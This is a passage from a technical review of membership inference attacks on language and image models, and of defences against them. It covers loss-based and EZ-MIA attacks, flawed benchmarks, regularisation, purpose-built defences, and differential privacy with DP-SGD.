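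- **Min-K%:** The attacker averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, often the bottom 20%. An unfamiliar text is more likely to contain a few words that surprise the model badly.
- **Min-K%++:** Before picking out the lowest-scoring tokens, the attacker adjusts each log-probability for what the model expected at that position. The token's score is (log *p* − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the model's whole vocabulary.
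- **Perturbation:** The attacker changes some words or letters and checks how much worse the model predicts the altered text. A large drop suggests that the model learned the exact wording.

These attacks cost almost nothing, and early evaluations made them look effective. Hayes and colleagues put the reported AUCs at around 0.8. But many of those evaluations were flawed because they took members from before a model's training cutoff and non-members from after it, as researchers seldom knew exactly what the model had trained on. WikiMIA, one such test set, uses Wikipedia text from before 2017 as members and text from after 2023 as non-members. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists several others built the same way from patents and programmers' questions.

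Texts from different years differ in topic and vocabulary. A page about an event in 2023 can't have been in the training data of a model from 2022, and anyone can tell this without querying the model. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes classifiers that use such differences, also without querying the model, and reach high AUCs on date-based test sets. A high AUC on such a set is therefore no evidence that an attack detects membership.

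The apparent success mostly disappears when members and non-members come from the same source. *Excess Separability* describes a 2024 experiment by Duan and colleagues on Pythia, a family of open models with published training data, in which attacks without shadow models barely beat chance on models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters. *CheckMIABench* (2026) took members from text that Pythia models had processed before a certain point in training and non-members from text scheduled for later, then cleaned the split. No attack had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on any model from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

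Shi and colleagues got somewhat better results on OLMo 2 models of 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They matched members and non-members on text quality, date and vocabulary where they could, and confirmed that a classifier using only the words in each text did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart. Of the 18 attacks they tested, two tied for the best average AUC, 0.68, and one of these was the zlib attack, among the simplest. Much of the success came from curated maths problems, which were far easier to detect than other text. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs shifted by up to 0.42, more than twice the 0.18 by which the best attacks beat guessing.

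Even matched texts can differ in predictability. Banaei and colleagues paired documents by source, length and predictability, then trained on one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip. The best attack without a comparison model had an AUC of 0.566, and none found more than 1.6% of members at an FPR of 1%. They conclude that these attacks mainly measure how predictable a text is for the model.

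### One very close comparison model

Weak results could mean that the attacks are poor or that training leaves little trace of any one document. To separate these explanations, Banaei and colleagues started from a published checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, a copy saved partway through training, and repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training. They inserted one document from each of 7,814 pairs into the data and used the resulting model as the target. The Allen Institute's released model had trained on the same data in the same order, except for the passages these documents replaced. It therefore shows almost exactly how the target would have responded to each document without training on it, which no real attacker could know.

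Banaei and colleagues scored each document by how much higher its likelihood was under the altered model than under the released one. For documents that the model trained on once, this gave an AUC of 0.767 but identified only 3.8% of members at an FPR of 1%, and 0.19% at an FPR of 0.1%. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised these detection rates to 8.8% and 2.9%. Training on a document once has a detectable effect, but training also changes the likelihood of documents the model has never seen. The inserted papers raised the likelihood of unused arXiv papers by more than an inserted paper's own inclusion in the training data raised its likelihood.

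A real attacker could come close to this ideal with one shadow model. Using another official run, trained on the same data in a different order, as the shadow model gave an AUC of 0.745 and found 3.7% of members at an FPR of 1%. Repeating only this last stage takes about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, one-eightieth of the compute for full pre-training, and would cost about $1,300 on the assumptions above. But the attacker would need both the intermediate checkpoint and the owner's data. Using the free checkpoint itself as the comparison gave an AUC of only 0.603.

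Repetition made individual documents much easier to find. For arXiv papers, the share of members found at a false positive rate of 1% rose from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. These figures are rough because each level of repetition had only about 100 pairs.

An attacker can also test whether a model was trained on a whole collection, such as one publisher's articles. With the near-identical model for comparison, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting this, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test needed 14 pairs with a retrained shadow model and 87 with the free checkpoint. It also requires similar documents that the model's owner certainly didn't use for training, which outsiders may find hard to obtain.

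### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning can make an attack easier to run and the evidence of membership stronger. Developers often start from a public base model, which never trained on the private data but shares the target's architecture and most of what it learned. An attacker can download the base model and compare the target with it, instead of training a comparison model. Fine-tuning sets are also small, and the model often trains on them several times, which makes it more likely to memorize individual examples.

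Earlier attacks on fine-tuned models still involved some training. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) describes a less compute-intensive alternative to LiRA that trains a single shadow model on public text. Because public text may not resemble the private data, SPV-MIA instead trains the shadow model on text it prompts the target model to generate.

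Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, removed the training altogether. Their attack, EZ-MIA, works as follows:

1. The attacker runs the text once through the fine-tuned target and once through the base model, recording the log-probability of each actual token.
2. The attacker keeps only the positions where the target's top prediction was wrong.
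3. At those positions, the attacker adds up all the increases in log-probability from the base model to the target, and separately all the decreases.
4. The attacker divides the total increase by the total decrease and flags the text if the result exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the target model gets four tokens wrong, and their log-probabilities changed by +1.2, +0.8, −0.3 and −0.2. The rises total 2.0 and the falls total 0.5, so the score is 2.0/0.5, or 4. For a text outside the training set, rises and falls are more likely to cancel out, giving a score nearer 1.

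Wrong predictions are informative about membership because training corrects them most strongly, and only texts in the training set receive this correction directly. The strength of the correction is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives the correct token. It is therefore 19 times as strong when *p* is 5% as when *p* is 95%.

Ilić and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members from each of three text collections, after three passes of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned all 124 million parameters of GPT-2. For Llama-2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, they used LoRA, which uses fewer resources by training only a small set of added parameters. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 1%. The "loss difference" attack uses the same free base model but averages over all tokens.

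| Target | Fine-tuning text | Loss difference | SPV-MIA | EZ-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full | Wikipedia | 5.2% | 17.5% | 66.3% |
| GPT-2, full | Short news items | 2.0% | 18.1% | 39.4% |
| GPT-2, full | News articles | 14.7% | 31.4% | 82.6% |
| Llama-2, LoRA | Wikipedia | 2.5% | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| Llama-2, LoRA | Short news items | 3.8% | 15.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama-2, LoRA | News articles | 5.5% | 5.3% | 17.6% |

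At the stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%, EZ-MIA found 14.0%, 9.8% and 33.1% of GPT-2's members in the three collections. SPV-MIA found 1.8% of the members in the Wikipedia text.

Judging all 20,000 texts takes less than half the computation of fine-tuning the GPT-2 target, because each text needs only two predictions and no parameter updates. SPV-MIA needs about 42 predictions per text, which in total take as much computation as roughly nine fine-tuning runs, and it must also train its shadow model. LiRA with 256 shadow models would take 256 fine-tuning runs. These comparisons exclude pre-training, which the attacker does not have to repeat.

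The fine-tuning method mattered more than model size. On the news articles, EZ-MIA found 99.0% of members when Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned all of Llama-2's parameters, but 17.6% when they used LoRA. For GPT-2, the share fell from 82.6% to 1.5%. They tried only one LoRA configuration, so other settings could leak more or less.

EZ-MIA's false positives tended to be short texts that the base model predicted badly, and the members it missed tended to be long, so an attacker can partly anticipate its errors. The attacker must know which base model the owner used, or have a similar one, and needs access to the target model's token probabilities. Ilić and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models and expect a much weaker signal from pre-training on web text.

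## Regularisation, transfer learning and other defences without a guarantee

How an owner trains a model can matter as much as which attack it later faces. EZ-MIA detected almost no leakage when GPT-2 was fine-tuned on news articles with LoRA. Standard training methods for classifiers also affect leakage. Those that reduce it tend to improve accuracy on new data, so most owners already have a reason to use them. The only evidence for these defences is that known attacks do worse against them, and none of them limits what a future attack might find.

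### How standard training methods narrow the confidence gap

LiRA succeeds when training on a record makes the model much more confident about it. Regularisation methods, which stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, also limit that extra confidence.

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. A network usually needs large parameters to give near-certain answers, so weight decay lowers its confidence unless training on the data keeps raising it. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, which stops the network from relying on a few units that respond to one particular picture. Both add almost no time per step, although a model with heavy dropout may need more passes over the data. Early stopping ends training once the loss on held-out records stops improving. It saves time, but the owner can't train on those records.

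Data augmentation alters the training pictures, so the model rarely trains on exactly the same one twice. Owners often rotate or recolour pictures as well as mirroring and shifting them. A stronger method, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the areas. If 70% of the result shows a dog and 30% a cat, training pushes the model towards 70% confidence in "dog" instead of 100%. Preparing the altered pictures takes little computation and can run alongside training, but the model may again need more passes over the data.

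Transfer learning takes a model trained on a large public dataset and fine-tunes it on the private records. The model can already recognise shapes and textures, so it needs only a few passes over the private data and has less need to memorise individual records.

### What these methods do to LiRA

Jebreel and Sánchez, with Mona Khalil and Josep Domingo-Ferrer, measured the effect on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB (51,839 pictures of traffic signs in 43 classes) and Purchase-100 (197,324 shopping records). For each dataset and training method, they trained 256 models on random halves of the data and used each in turn as the target. The baseline models followed the recipe from the original LiRA experiments, which includes mild weight decay and, for CIFAR pictures, some augmentation. The regularised models had more weight decay and dropout, and those trained on pictures also had stronger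 augmentation. The transfer models combined such regularisation with a network pre-trained on ImageNet. The table gives the results for adaptive LiRA.

| Dataset | Training | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Baseline | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | Regularised | 94.1% | 1.88 | 2.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Regularised, with transfer | 97.0% | 1.36 | 0.52% |
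| CIFAR-100 | Baseline | 69.3% | 10.16 | 15.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | Regularised | 68.2% | 1.50 | 3.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | Regularised, with transfer | 83.6% | 1.84 | 2.37% |
| GTSRB | Baseline | 98.7% | 1.37 | 0.27% |
| GTSRB | Regularised, with transfer | 98.9% | 1.01 | 0.11% |
| Purchase-100 | Baseline | 94.9% | 1.70 | 4.49% |
| Purchase-100 | Regularised | 93.2% | 1.22 | 0.83% |

On CIFAR-10, the model owner gains both accuracy and privacy. Regularisation alone lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on CIFAR-100 and nearly two on Purchase-100, but transfer learning improved accuracy wherever Jebreel and Sánchez tried it.

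Regularisation narrows the confidence gap by lowering the model's confidence on training pictures, while transfer learning narrows it by raising confidence on new ones. On CIFAR-10, regularisation raised the average training loss to 0.1351, which corresponds to 87% confidence on training pictures instead of 99.7%, and confidence on new pictures stayed near 80%. Adding transfer learning raised confidence on new pictures to about 85%, with confidence on training pictures at 89%.

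The headline reductions slightly overstate the protection, because an attacker can adapt to the defence. LiRA with one shared variance for all records did better against the protected models than the version in the table, finding 3.48% of members of the regularised CIFAR-10 models and 0.83% of members of the transfer models. An attacker who always picks the better version therefore finds about two thirds fewer members when the model is regularised and about eleven twelfths fewer when both methods are used.

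A non-adaptive attacker finds fewer members. The shared-variance version of the attack found 4.54% of members for the baseline models, 1.48% for the regularised models and 0.25% for the transfer models. Transfer learning therefore also makes the attack require more computation, since an attacker who wants the higher rates must train new shadow models for every batch of candidates.

The remaining leakage is small on average but well above chance. Each CIFAR-10 model was trained on about 25,000 pictures. Against the transfer models, the better adaptive attack would correctly flag about 210 of these pictures and wrongly flag about 25 non-members. On CIFAR-100, LiRA still found members at 24 times the rate of random flagging after both methods.

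### Which method does the work

The transfer models in the table also use a different network, EfficientNet-V2, so their extra protection could come from the network as well as from fine-tuning. To separate the two, Jebreel and Sánchez fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-18, the network they had used for the other CIFAR-10 models. Its accuracy was 95.1% and LiRA found 0.78% of members, so most of the extra protection came from fine-tuning.

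They also varied the regularisation methods one at a time on a small WideResNet, another common image network. The TPRs below are for shared-variance LiRA on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Change to the baseline recipe | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 26.1 | 5.93% |
| Stronger augmentation with CutMix | 93.7% | 1.59 | 1.87% |
| 25% dropout | 92.2% | 3.07 | 2.24% |
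| 50% dropout | 90.0% | 1.75 | 1.01% |
| 10 times the weight decay | 92.2% | 2.10 | 1.39% |
| 100 times the weight decay | 18.9% | 1.00 | 0.10% |
| Stronger augmentation, 10% dropout and twice the weight decay | 93.2% | 1.42 | 1.21% |

Stronger augmentation gave the best trade-off, removing about two thirds of the leakage while lowering accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The lightest dropout that removed more, at 35%, lowered accuracy by about 2.3 points. The combination in the last row removed four fifths of the leakage and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. With 100 times the weight decay, the attack did no better than guessing, but the model had learned almost nothing.

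### The loss ratio as a warning sign

An owner can calculate the loss ratio without running an attack or doing any additional training. It takes one pass over the training data and one over held-out data. Across 41 configurations, Jebreel and Sánchez found that LiRA's TPR rose with the loss ratio, and that models with a ratio below 2 were much less vulnerable than the rest. They propose the ratio as a low-compute indicator of risk.

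The threshold of 2 doesn't carry over reliably between datasets. The baseline shopping model had a lower ratio than the regularised CIFAR-10 model (1.70 against 1.88), yet LiRA found 4.49% of the shopping model's members and only 2.72% of the CIFAR-10 model's. A ratio near 1 can also mean that the model fits nothing well, as with the extreme weight decay above, so the owner has to check accuracy too. The ratio seems most useful for comparing recipes on the same data. Because it is an average, it doesn't show whether a few records are badly exposed.

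### Thresholds and precision

The TPRs so far assume a threshold set with the target's own scores on known members and non-members, which an outside attacker doesn't have. Jebreel and Sánchez also tested thresholds set on the shadow models alone. They found the threshold that would give the planned FPR on each shadow model, then used the median. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for standard adaptive LiRA, with precision averaged over the targets.

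| Training | Planned FPR | TPR | Precision, 10% prior | Precision, 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.001% | 3.99% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Regularised | 0.001% | 0.22% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Regularised, with transfer | 0.001% | 0.08% | 70.8% | 49.1% |
| Baseline | 0.1% | 10.25% | 91.9% | 51.2% |
| Regularised | 0.1% | 2.83% | 72.8% | 21.6% |
| Regularised, with transfer | 0.1% | 0.56% | 37.3% | 5.2% |

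Jebreel and Sánchez attribute much of the loss of precision to thresholds that transfer poorly from one model to another. If a model is overconfident, many members score far above non-members, and any threshold in between works. Regularisation brings the two sets of scores closer together. The right threshold then lies in the far tail of the non-member scores, where its position depends on a few unusual records and on the random details of each training run. A threshold that suits most models can therefore produce many false positives on another.

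The size of this effect depends on the planned FPR. At 0.1%, with a 10% prior, precision on the transfer models would be about 37% whether the threshold came from their own scores or from the shadow models. On the regularised models, it would be about 76% with a threshold from their own scores and about 73% with the one from the shadow models. Most of the fall in precision at this setting comes from the lower TPR.

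Bad thresholds matter more when the attacker aims for an FPR of 0.001%, but the experiment measures their effect coarsely. Each target had about 25,000 non-members, so a single false positive gives an FPR of 0.004%. A threshold set on the target's own scores must therefore produce no false positives, which makes its precision 100% by construction. For the regularised models, the average FPR was 0.033%, with a standard deviation of 0.466 percentage points. One target out of 256 with an FPR of about 7.5%, and almost no false positives on the rest, would produce both numbers. The attacker may therefore face a very high FPR on a few targets, without knowing which ones, rather than a moderate error on every target.

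Sharing one variance across records again helps the attacker. Against the regularised CIFAR-10 models at a planned FPR of 0.001%, this version of LiRA found 0.64% of members, about 160 pictures. Its average precision at a 10% prior was 96.7%, above the 95% that Jebreel and colleagues require of a reliable attack in their critical review. Against the transfer learning models, precision at the same prior was 83.5%. At a 1% prior, it was 80% for the regularised models and 59% for the transfer learning models.

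### What pre-training and tuning cost

Transfer learning requires little training by the owner, but someone must first pre-train the model, which takes far more computation. Jebreel and Sánchez fine-tuned EfficientNet-V2 for 5 passes over the private pictures, compared with up to 100 passes for a model trained from scratch. Pre-training on ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures for 90 passes, a common length, means processing about 115 million pictures, counting repeats. Training a CIFAR-10 model on 25,000 pictures for 100 passes means processing 2.5 million, and ImageNet networks usually process larger pictures.

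The owner avoids this drawback only if a suitable public model exists. CIFAR-10 is a favourable case because ImageNet contains the same ten kinds of object. A hospital with an unusual type of scan may not find a public model trained on data that similar to its own. Fine-tuning also doesn't hide which records the public model was trained on.

The attacker can download the same public model. An attack with 256 shadow models still takes 256 fine-tuning runs like the owner's, but each run is now short. Every hour cut from the owner's training time saves the attacker 256 hours.

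Finding good settings also takes computing time that is easy to overlook. The comparison on the small WideResNet covered 22 configurations. On the graphics card that Jebreel and Sánchez used, training one CIFAR-10 model took about 7 minutes and training 256 took about 29 hours. At that speed, an owner could train one model for each of 22 configurations in under three hours and compare their loss ratios. Running LiRA with 256 shadow models on every configuration would take nearly four weeks. The owner can reuse the chosen settings for later versions of the model as long as they still suit the data.

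### More examples per class

Fine-tuned models leak less when each class has more training examples. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, derived the rate from a simple classifier that stores the average of the training examples in each class and compares new records with those averages. With *S* examples per class, one record contributes 1/*S* of its class's average. The random variation from the other examples shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√*S*. Dividing the first by the second shows that the record's signal, measured against the noise, also shrinks as 1/√*S*. For large *S*, this gives

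TPR − FPR ≈ *c* / √*S*

where *c* depends on the record and the chosen FPR. Halving the attacker's advantage takes four times as many examples per class, and cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many.

Suppose that with 100 examples per class, membership raises a record's score by one standard deviation. At an FPR of 0.1%, an attack that knows the score distributions of members and non-members exactly detects the record 1.8% of the time. With 400 examples per class, the shift is half a standard deviation and the detection rate is 0.48%. With 10,000, the rate is 0.14%, barely above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Going from 100 to 400 examples reduces the attack's advantage by more than the half that the square-root rule predicts, because the rule is accurate only when the signal is weak.

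Tobaben and colleagues checked the rule by training a new final layer on a large pre-trained image network, using many small datasets and 256 shadow models. A formula based only on the number of classes and the examples per class explained 93% of the variation in the logarithm of the attacker's advantage at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The advantage fell at roughly the square-root rate at high false positive rates, and faster at low ones. The formula also predicted leakage fairly well for a different pre-trained network, but underestimated it for models trained from scratch.

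As the dataset grew, the most exposed record gained protection more slowly than the average record. Tobaben and colleagues extrapolated from their measurements that protecting such records adequately would take an extremely large dataset. A clinic with a few dozen patients per diagnosis can't rely on dataset size for protection.

### Purpose-built defences and where they charge the owner

Researchers have also designed defences specifically against membership inference. Some add work during training, some require extra models and some act on every query. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* proposes one of the newest and rates the computing overhead of several rivals. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) rebuilt and tested some of the same defences in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*.

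| Defence | What the owner pays for | Overhead rating |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularisation | An attack model trained alongside the classifier | Moderate |
| RelaxLoss | A modified training step | Low |
| HAMP | A modified training objective and altered outputs | Low |
| SELENA | 25 extra models, then a final one | Moderate |
| MemGuard | A search for suitable noise at every query | High, when serving |
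| DynaNoise | Random noise at every query | Low |

Adversarial regularisation sets up a contest during training. An attack model learns to recognise members from the classifier's outputs, while the classifier learns to predict correctly and to defeat the attack model:

classifier's objective = prediction loss + λ × attack model's success

A larger λ gives more weight to privacy. The owner has to train the second network and find a good λ, and the result is sensitive to that choice.

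RelaxLoss is a simpler defence in which the owner picks a target for the training loss and trains normally while the loss is above it. When the loss on a batch falls below the target, the algorithm takes a step that raises the loss. Aerni and colleagues used a target of about 0.59, which corresponds to a confidence of only 55% in the correct class. HAMP also discourages confident predictions during training. When the trained model is queried, HAMP replaces its probabilities with random ones that keep the classes in the same order.

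SELENA trains 25 "teacher" models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a "student" to copy their predictions. For each training record, the student copies only teachers that didn't train on it, so the student should learn to treat members like non-members. With its developers' settings, each record has ten such teachers, so each teacher trains on about 60% of the data. If training time grows in proportion to the amount of data, training the teachers takes about as much time as 15 training runs of the target model, and the student adds one more. That is much more than the "moderate" rating suggests, and the training must be repeated for every release, although serving the student takes no more compute than serving an undefended model.

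Data-free distillation trains a teacher on the private data, then trains a student to match the teacher's predictions on synthetic pictures from a generator instead of on the private records. In the version that Aerni and colleagues tested, the generator added 256 pictures to a store 240 times, and each time the student trained for five passes over the store. If the store keeps every picture, the student processes about 37 million pictures, counting repeats, compared with 10 million for their undefended model. Training the teacher and the generator adds further computation.

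For each query, MemGuard searches for small changes to the model's output probabilities that mislead an attack classifier but keep the predicted label. The trained model stays unchanged, but the search slows serving. DynaNoise avoids this search by adding random noise to the model's raw outputs and then smoothing them into probabilities. It sets the amount of noise from the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes.

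DynaNoise's developers acknowledge that an attacker can repeat a query and average the answers to reduce the noise. Averaging 100 answers reduces it to a tenth. The developers assume that the service limits repeated queries, and suggest storing each noisy answer and returning it again. That would make repeating an identical query useless, but LiRA already queries slightly altered copies of each picture, and each copy would receive fresh noise. DynaNoise also doesn't address attacks that use only the predicted label.

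### Averages hide the most exposed records

Aerni and colleagues argue that most tests of such defences are misleading, mainly because of which records they attack. Even the TPR at a low FPR is an average over all members. They illustrate the problem with a deliberately absurd "name and shame" defence, which outputs 1 if one particular person's record was in the training set and 0 otherwise. This exposes that person completely, but in a test on *n* records it raises the TPR above the FPR by at most about 1/*n*, so the defence would look almost perfectly private in a large enough test.

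Real models show a milder version of the same pattern. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 undefended CIFAR-10 models to measure how often LiRA detected each picture, allowing false alarms in at most 0.1% of the models that hadn't trained on it. The detection rate was 99.9% for the most exposed picture, while the usual test, which averages over all pictures, gave about 4%. The most vulnerable pictures were mislabelled, ambiguous or atypical, such as a boat on land.

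Training 20,000 models for every defence would be impractical, so Aerni and colleagues planted 500 artificial records (canaries) that imitate the most exposed real records. They trained 64 models per defence, with each canary in half of them, and attacked each model using the other 63 as shadow models. With ordinary training, using 500 randomly mislabelled pictures as canaries gave a result close to the 99.9%. The 500 most vulnerable genuine pictures gave only 63%, because vulnerability drops quickly after the first few.

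The right canaries depend on the defence. Self-supervised learning first trains most of the network without labels, so a wrong label barely affects it. Aerni and colleagues therefore used pictures from ImageNet as canaries rather than mislabelled examples.

Attacking SELENA required pairs of near-identical pictures. Suppose a bird mislabelled as an aeroplane has a near-duplicate in the training set. Some teachers trained on the mislabelled bird but not on the near-duplicate, and they predict "aeroplane" for the near-duplicate. The student copies these predictions, so it still learns the wrong label. SELENA's developers had proved that the teachers reveal nothing about a record when queried on that record alone, but the proof doesn't cover what they reveal when queried on a similar record. The developers also considered such pairs unlikely in practice, but Aerni and colleagues found examples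 in CIFAR-10.

### Attacks fitted to the defence

The second objection is that researchers often test a defence with an attack that the defence happens to disable. HAMP scrambles the confidences that LiRA relies on, so LiRA found only 2.1% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. Aerni and colleagues replaced LiRA with an attack that queries 18 altered copies of a picture and records only whether the model labels each one correctly. The attack uses shadow models to learn which patterns of right and wrong labels indicate membership. It found almost three times as many members as LiRA.

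For self-supervised learning, Aerni and colleagues scored how similarly the model represents two altered copies of the same picture, since training rewards that similarity. The new score tripled the share of members found when the attacker had access to the network's internal representations, and raised it from 5.8% to 7.1% when the attacker had access only to the final outputs. They left out MemGuard and adversarial regularisation because earlier work had already circumvented both defences.

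The table combines both changes. The middle column shows LiRA's result on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, and the last column shows the fitted attack's result on canaries. Both results are at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Defence | Test accuracy | TPR, ordinary pictures | TPR, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
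| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Data-free distillation | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

Data-free distillation looks like the best of the purpose-built defences on ordinary pictures but is the second worst on canaries. Its student model never sees a private picture, yet the fitted test exposed nearly three quarters of the canaries. SELENA's 52.7% is close to the maximum possible on this test, because each mislabelled picture's twin was in the training set only half the time. When Aerni and colleagues put a mislabelled copy in every training set, SELENA's rate rose to 99.7%.

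These figures cover a single dataset, and the results for self-supervised learning assume an attacker who can see the model's internals. Exposure may be less extreme when the data contain no mislabelled or out-of-place records, but large real datasets usually contain some, and the owner seldom knows which they are.

### DP-SGD as a rival without its guarantee

The third objection concerns the comparison with DP-SGD, the standard way to train with differential privacy. Developers of other defences usually set DP-SGD to give a moderately strong guarantee, which greatly reduces its accuracy, and then show that their own method is more accurate. None of the evaluations that Aerni and colleagues examined included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They argue that, because the other defences offer no guarantee, it is fairer to reduce DP-SGD's noise until it reaches similar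 accuracy and then compare how well attacks work against each defence.

Tuned this way, DP-SGD clearly outperformed the other defences at medium and high accuracy. At about 88% accuracy, LiRA found 2.7% of the canaries, less than a tenth of the share it found against HAMP, the best purpose-built defence on that measure. The formal guarantees of all these DP-SGD models are too weak to be meaningful, so the evidence for their protection is experimental, as it is for the other defences. But raising accuracy from 91.1% to 91.9% increased the share of canaries found from 9.5% to 63.2%, and SELENA was then both more accurate and more private.

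Aerni and colleagues say their DP-SGD models needed about as much computation as the most efficient defences they studied. Their settings support this better for the high-accuracy model, which made 16 passes with eight altered copies of each picture, or 128 presentations per picture, against 200 for the undefended model. The medium-accuracy model made 200 passes with eight copies, or 1,600 presentations per picture. These counts leave out the extra work DP-SGD does for each example.

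### Does good regularisation answer the objection?

Jebreel and Sánchez argue that differential privacy may be unnecessary when a model generalises well enough, and that owners in sensitive fields should want accurate, well-regularised models anyway. They accept that scarce or unbalanced data can bring back the gap between a model's confidence on its training data and on unseen data. This is a serious exception, because sensitive datasets are often small.

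Their main results are averages over all records, so the first objection of Aerni and colleagues also applies to them. The undefended model that leaked every canary used mild augmentation and weight decay, but not the stronger methods that Jebreel and Sánchez recommend. Nobody in these studies planted canaries in a model trained with those stronger methods.

Some of Jebreel and Sánchez's measurements suggest what such a test might find. They repeated the regularised CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, with 256 new models each time. For each of 401 pictures, there was at least one repetition in which LiRA detected the picture in at least half of the 128 models trained on it, with no false alarm in the other 128. No picture reached that level in all 12 repetitions. The average detection rate at the same planned FPR was about 0.2%.

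## Differential privacy and its cost in compute and accuracy

Unlike the defences described so far, differential privacy (DP) limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Training with DP takes longer and usually makes the model less accurate.

### What the guarantee says

DP is a property of a training procedure, not of a single model. Training is partly random, so the same data can produce many different models, some more likely than others. Take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. A training procedure *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

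Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

A small ε (epsilon) means that one record barely changes how likely any outcome is. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.1 to 10 as the typical range for ε. The δ (delta) allows for rare failures. A procedure that published one training record, chosen at random from *n*, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/*n*, so δ has to be far smaller than 1/*n*.

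The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Let *S* be the set of models that would lead an attacker to flag a certain record as a member. If *D* contains the record and *D*′ doesn't, the probability on the left is the attack's true positive rate and the one on the right is its false positive rate, so

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The table shows the limits this inequality sets when δ is ignored, which is reasonable when δ is much smaller than the FPR. The inequality also limits precision, because TPR can be at most e^ε times FPR.

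| ε | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.001% FPR | Highest precision, 10% prior | Highest precision, 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.003% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.007% | 45% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 0.055% | 86% | 36% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 3.0% | 99.7% | 97% |

At ε = 8 and an FPR of 0.1%, the formula gives an upper limit of 298% on the TPR, which has no effect because a TPR can't exceed 100%. Applying the definition to the records that the attacker doesn't flag gives a second limit, but it still allows a TPR of 99.97%.

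### Why the attacker's computing power doesn't matter

The derivation holds however the attacker decides which models belong in *S*. The limit is the same even if they train a million shadow models, read the target's parameters or know every other record in the training set, because all of this happens after the random training procedure has produced the model. Extra computation can bring an attack closer to the limit but can't take it past the limit.

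In 2009, Ilya Mironov and colleagues defined a weaker notion, computational differential privacy, which requires the inequality to hold only for attackers with limited computing power. The attacker's running time may grow only polynomially with a security parameter, such as the length of an encryption key. If an owner publishes a differentially private statistic together with an encrypted copy of the raw data, an attacker with unlimited time could break the encryption, so the release isn't differentially private in the ordinary sense, but it can be in the computational sense. The notion is most useful when several organisations compute something jointly from data they won't show each other, because the encryption they rely on is secure only against attackers with limited computing power. The computation needed to train shadow models isn't enough to meet this definition, because LiRA takes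 a fixed multiple of the owner's own computation and nobody has proved that an attack requiring less is impossible.

### How DP-SGD works

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the computer takes a batch of examples, calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which the parameters should move to reduce the average loss, and moves them slightly that way. DP-SGD changes the procedure as follows:

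1. The owner draws each batch by including every record independently with the same small probability, so the batch size varies.
2. The computer calculates a separate gradient *g* for each example in the batch.
3. It shortens every gradient longer than a chosen length *C*, replacing *g* with *g* / max(1, ‖*g*‖/*C*), where ‖*g*‖ is the gradient's length. This is called clipping.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ*C* to every coordinate, and divides by the expected batch size.
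5. It updates the parameters with the result.
6. After the last step, a program called a privacy accountant calculates ε for the chosen δ from σ, the sampling probability and the number of steps.

With clipping, one record can shift the sum by at most *C*. At σ = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of *C*. Even an attacker who saw the noisy sum and knew every other gradient in the batch would detect the record only 1.8% of the time at an FPR of 0.1%.

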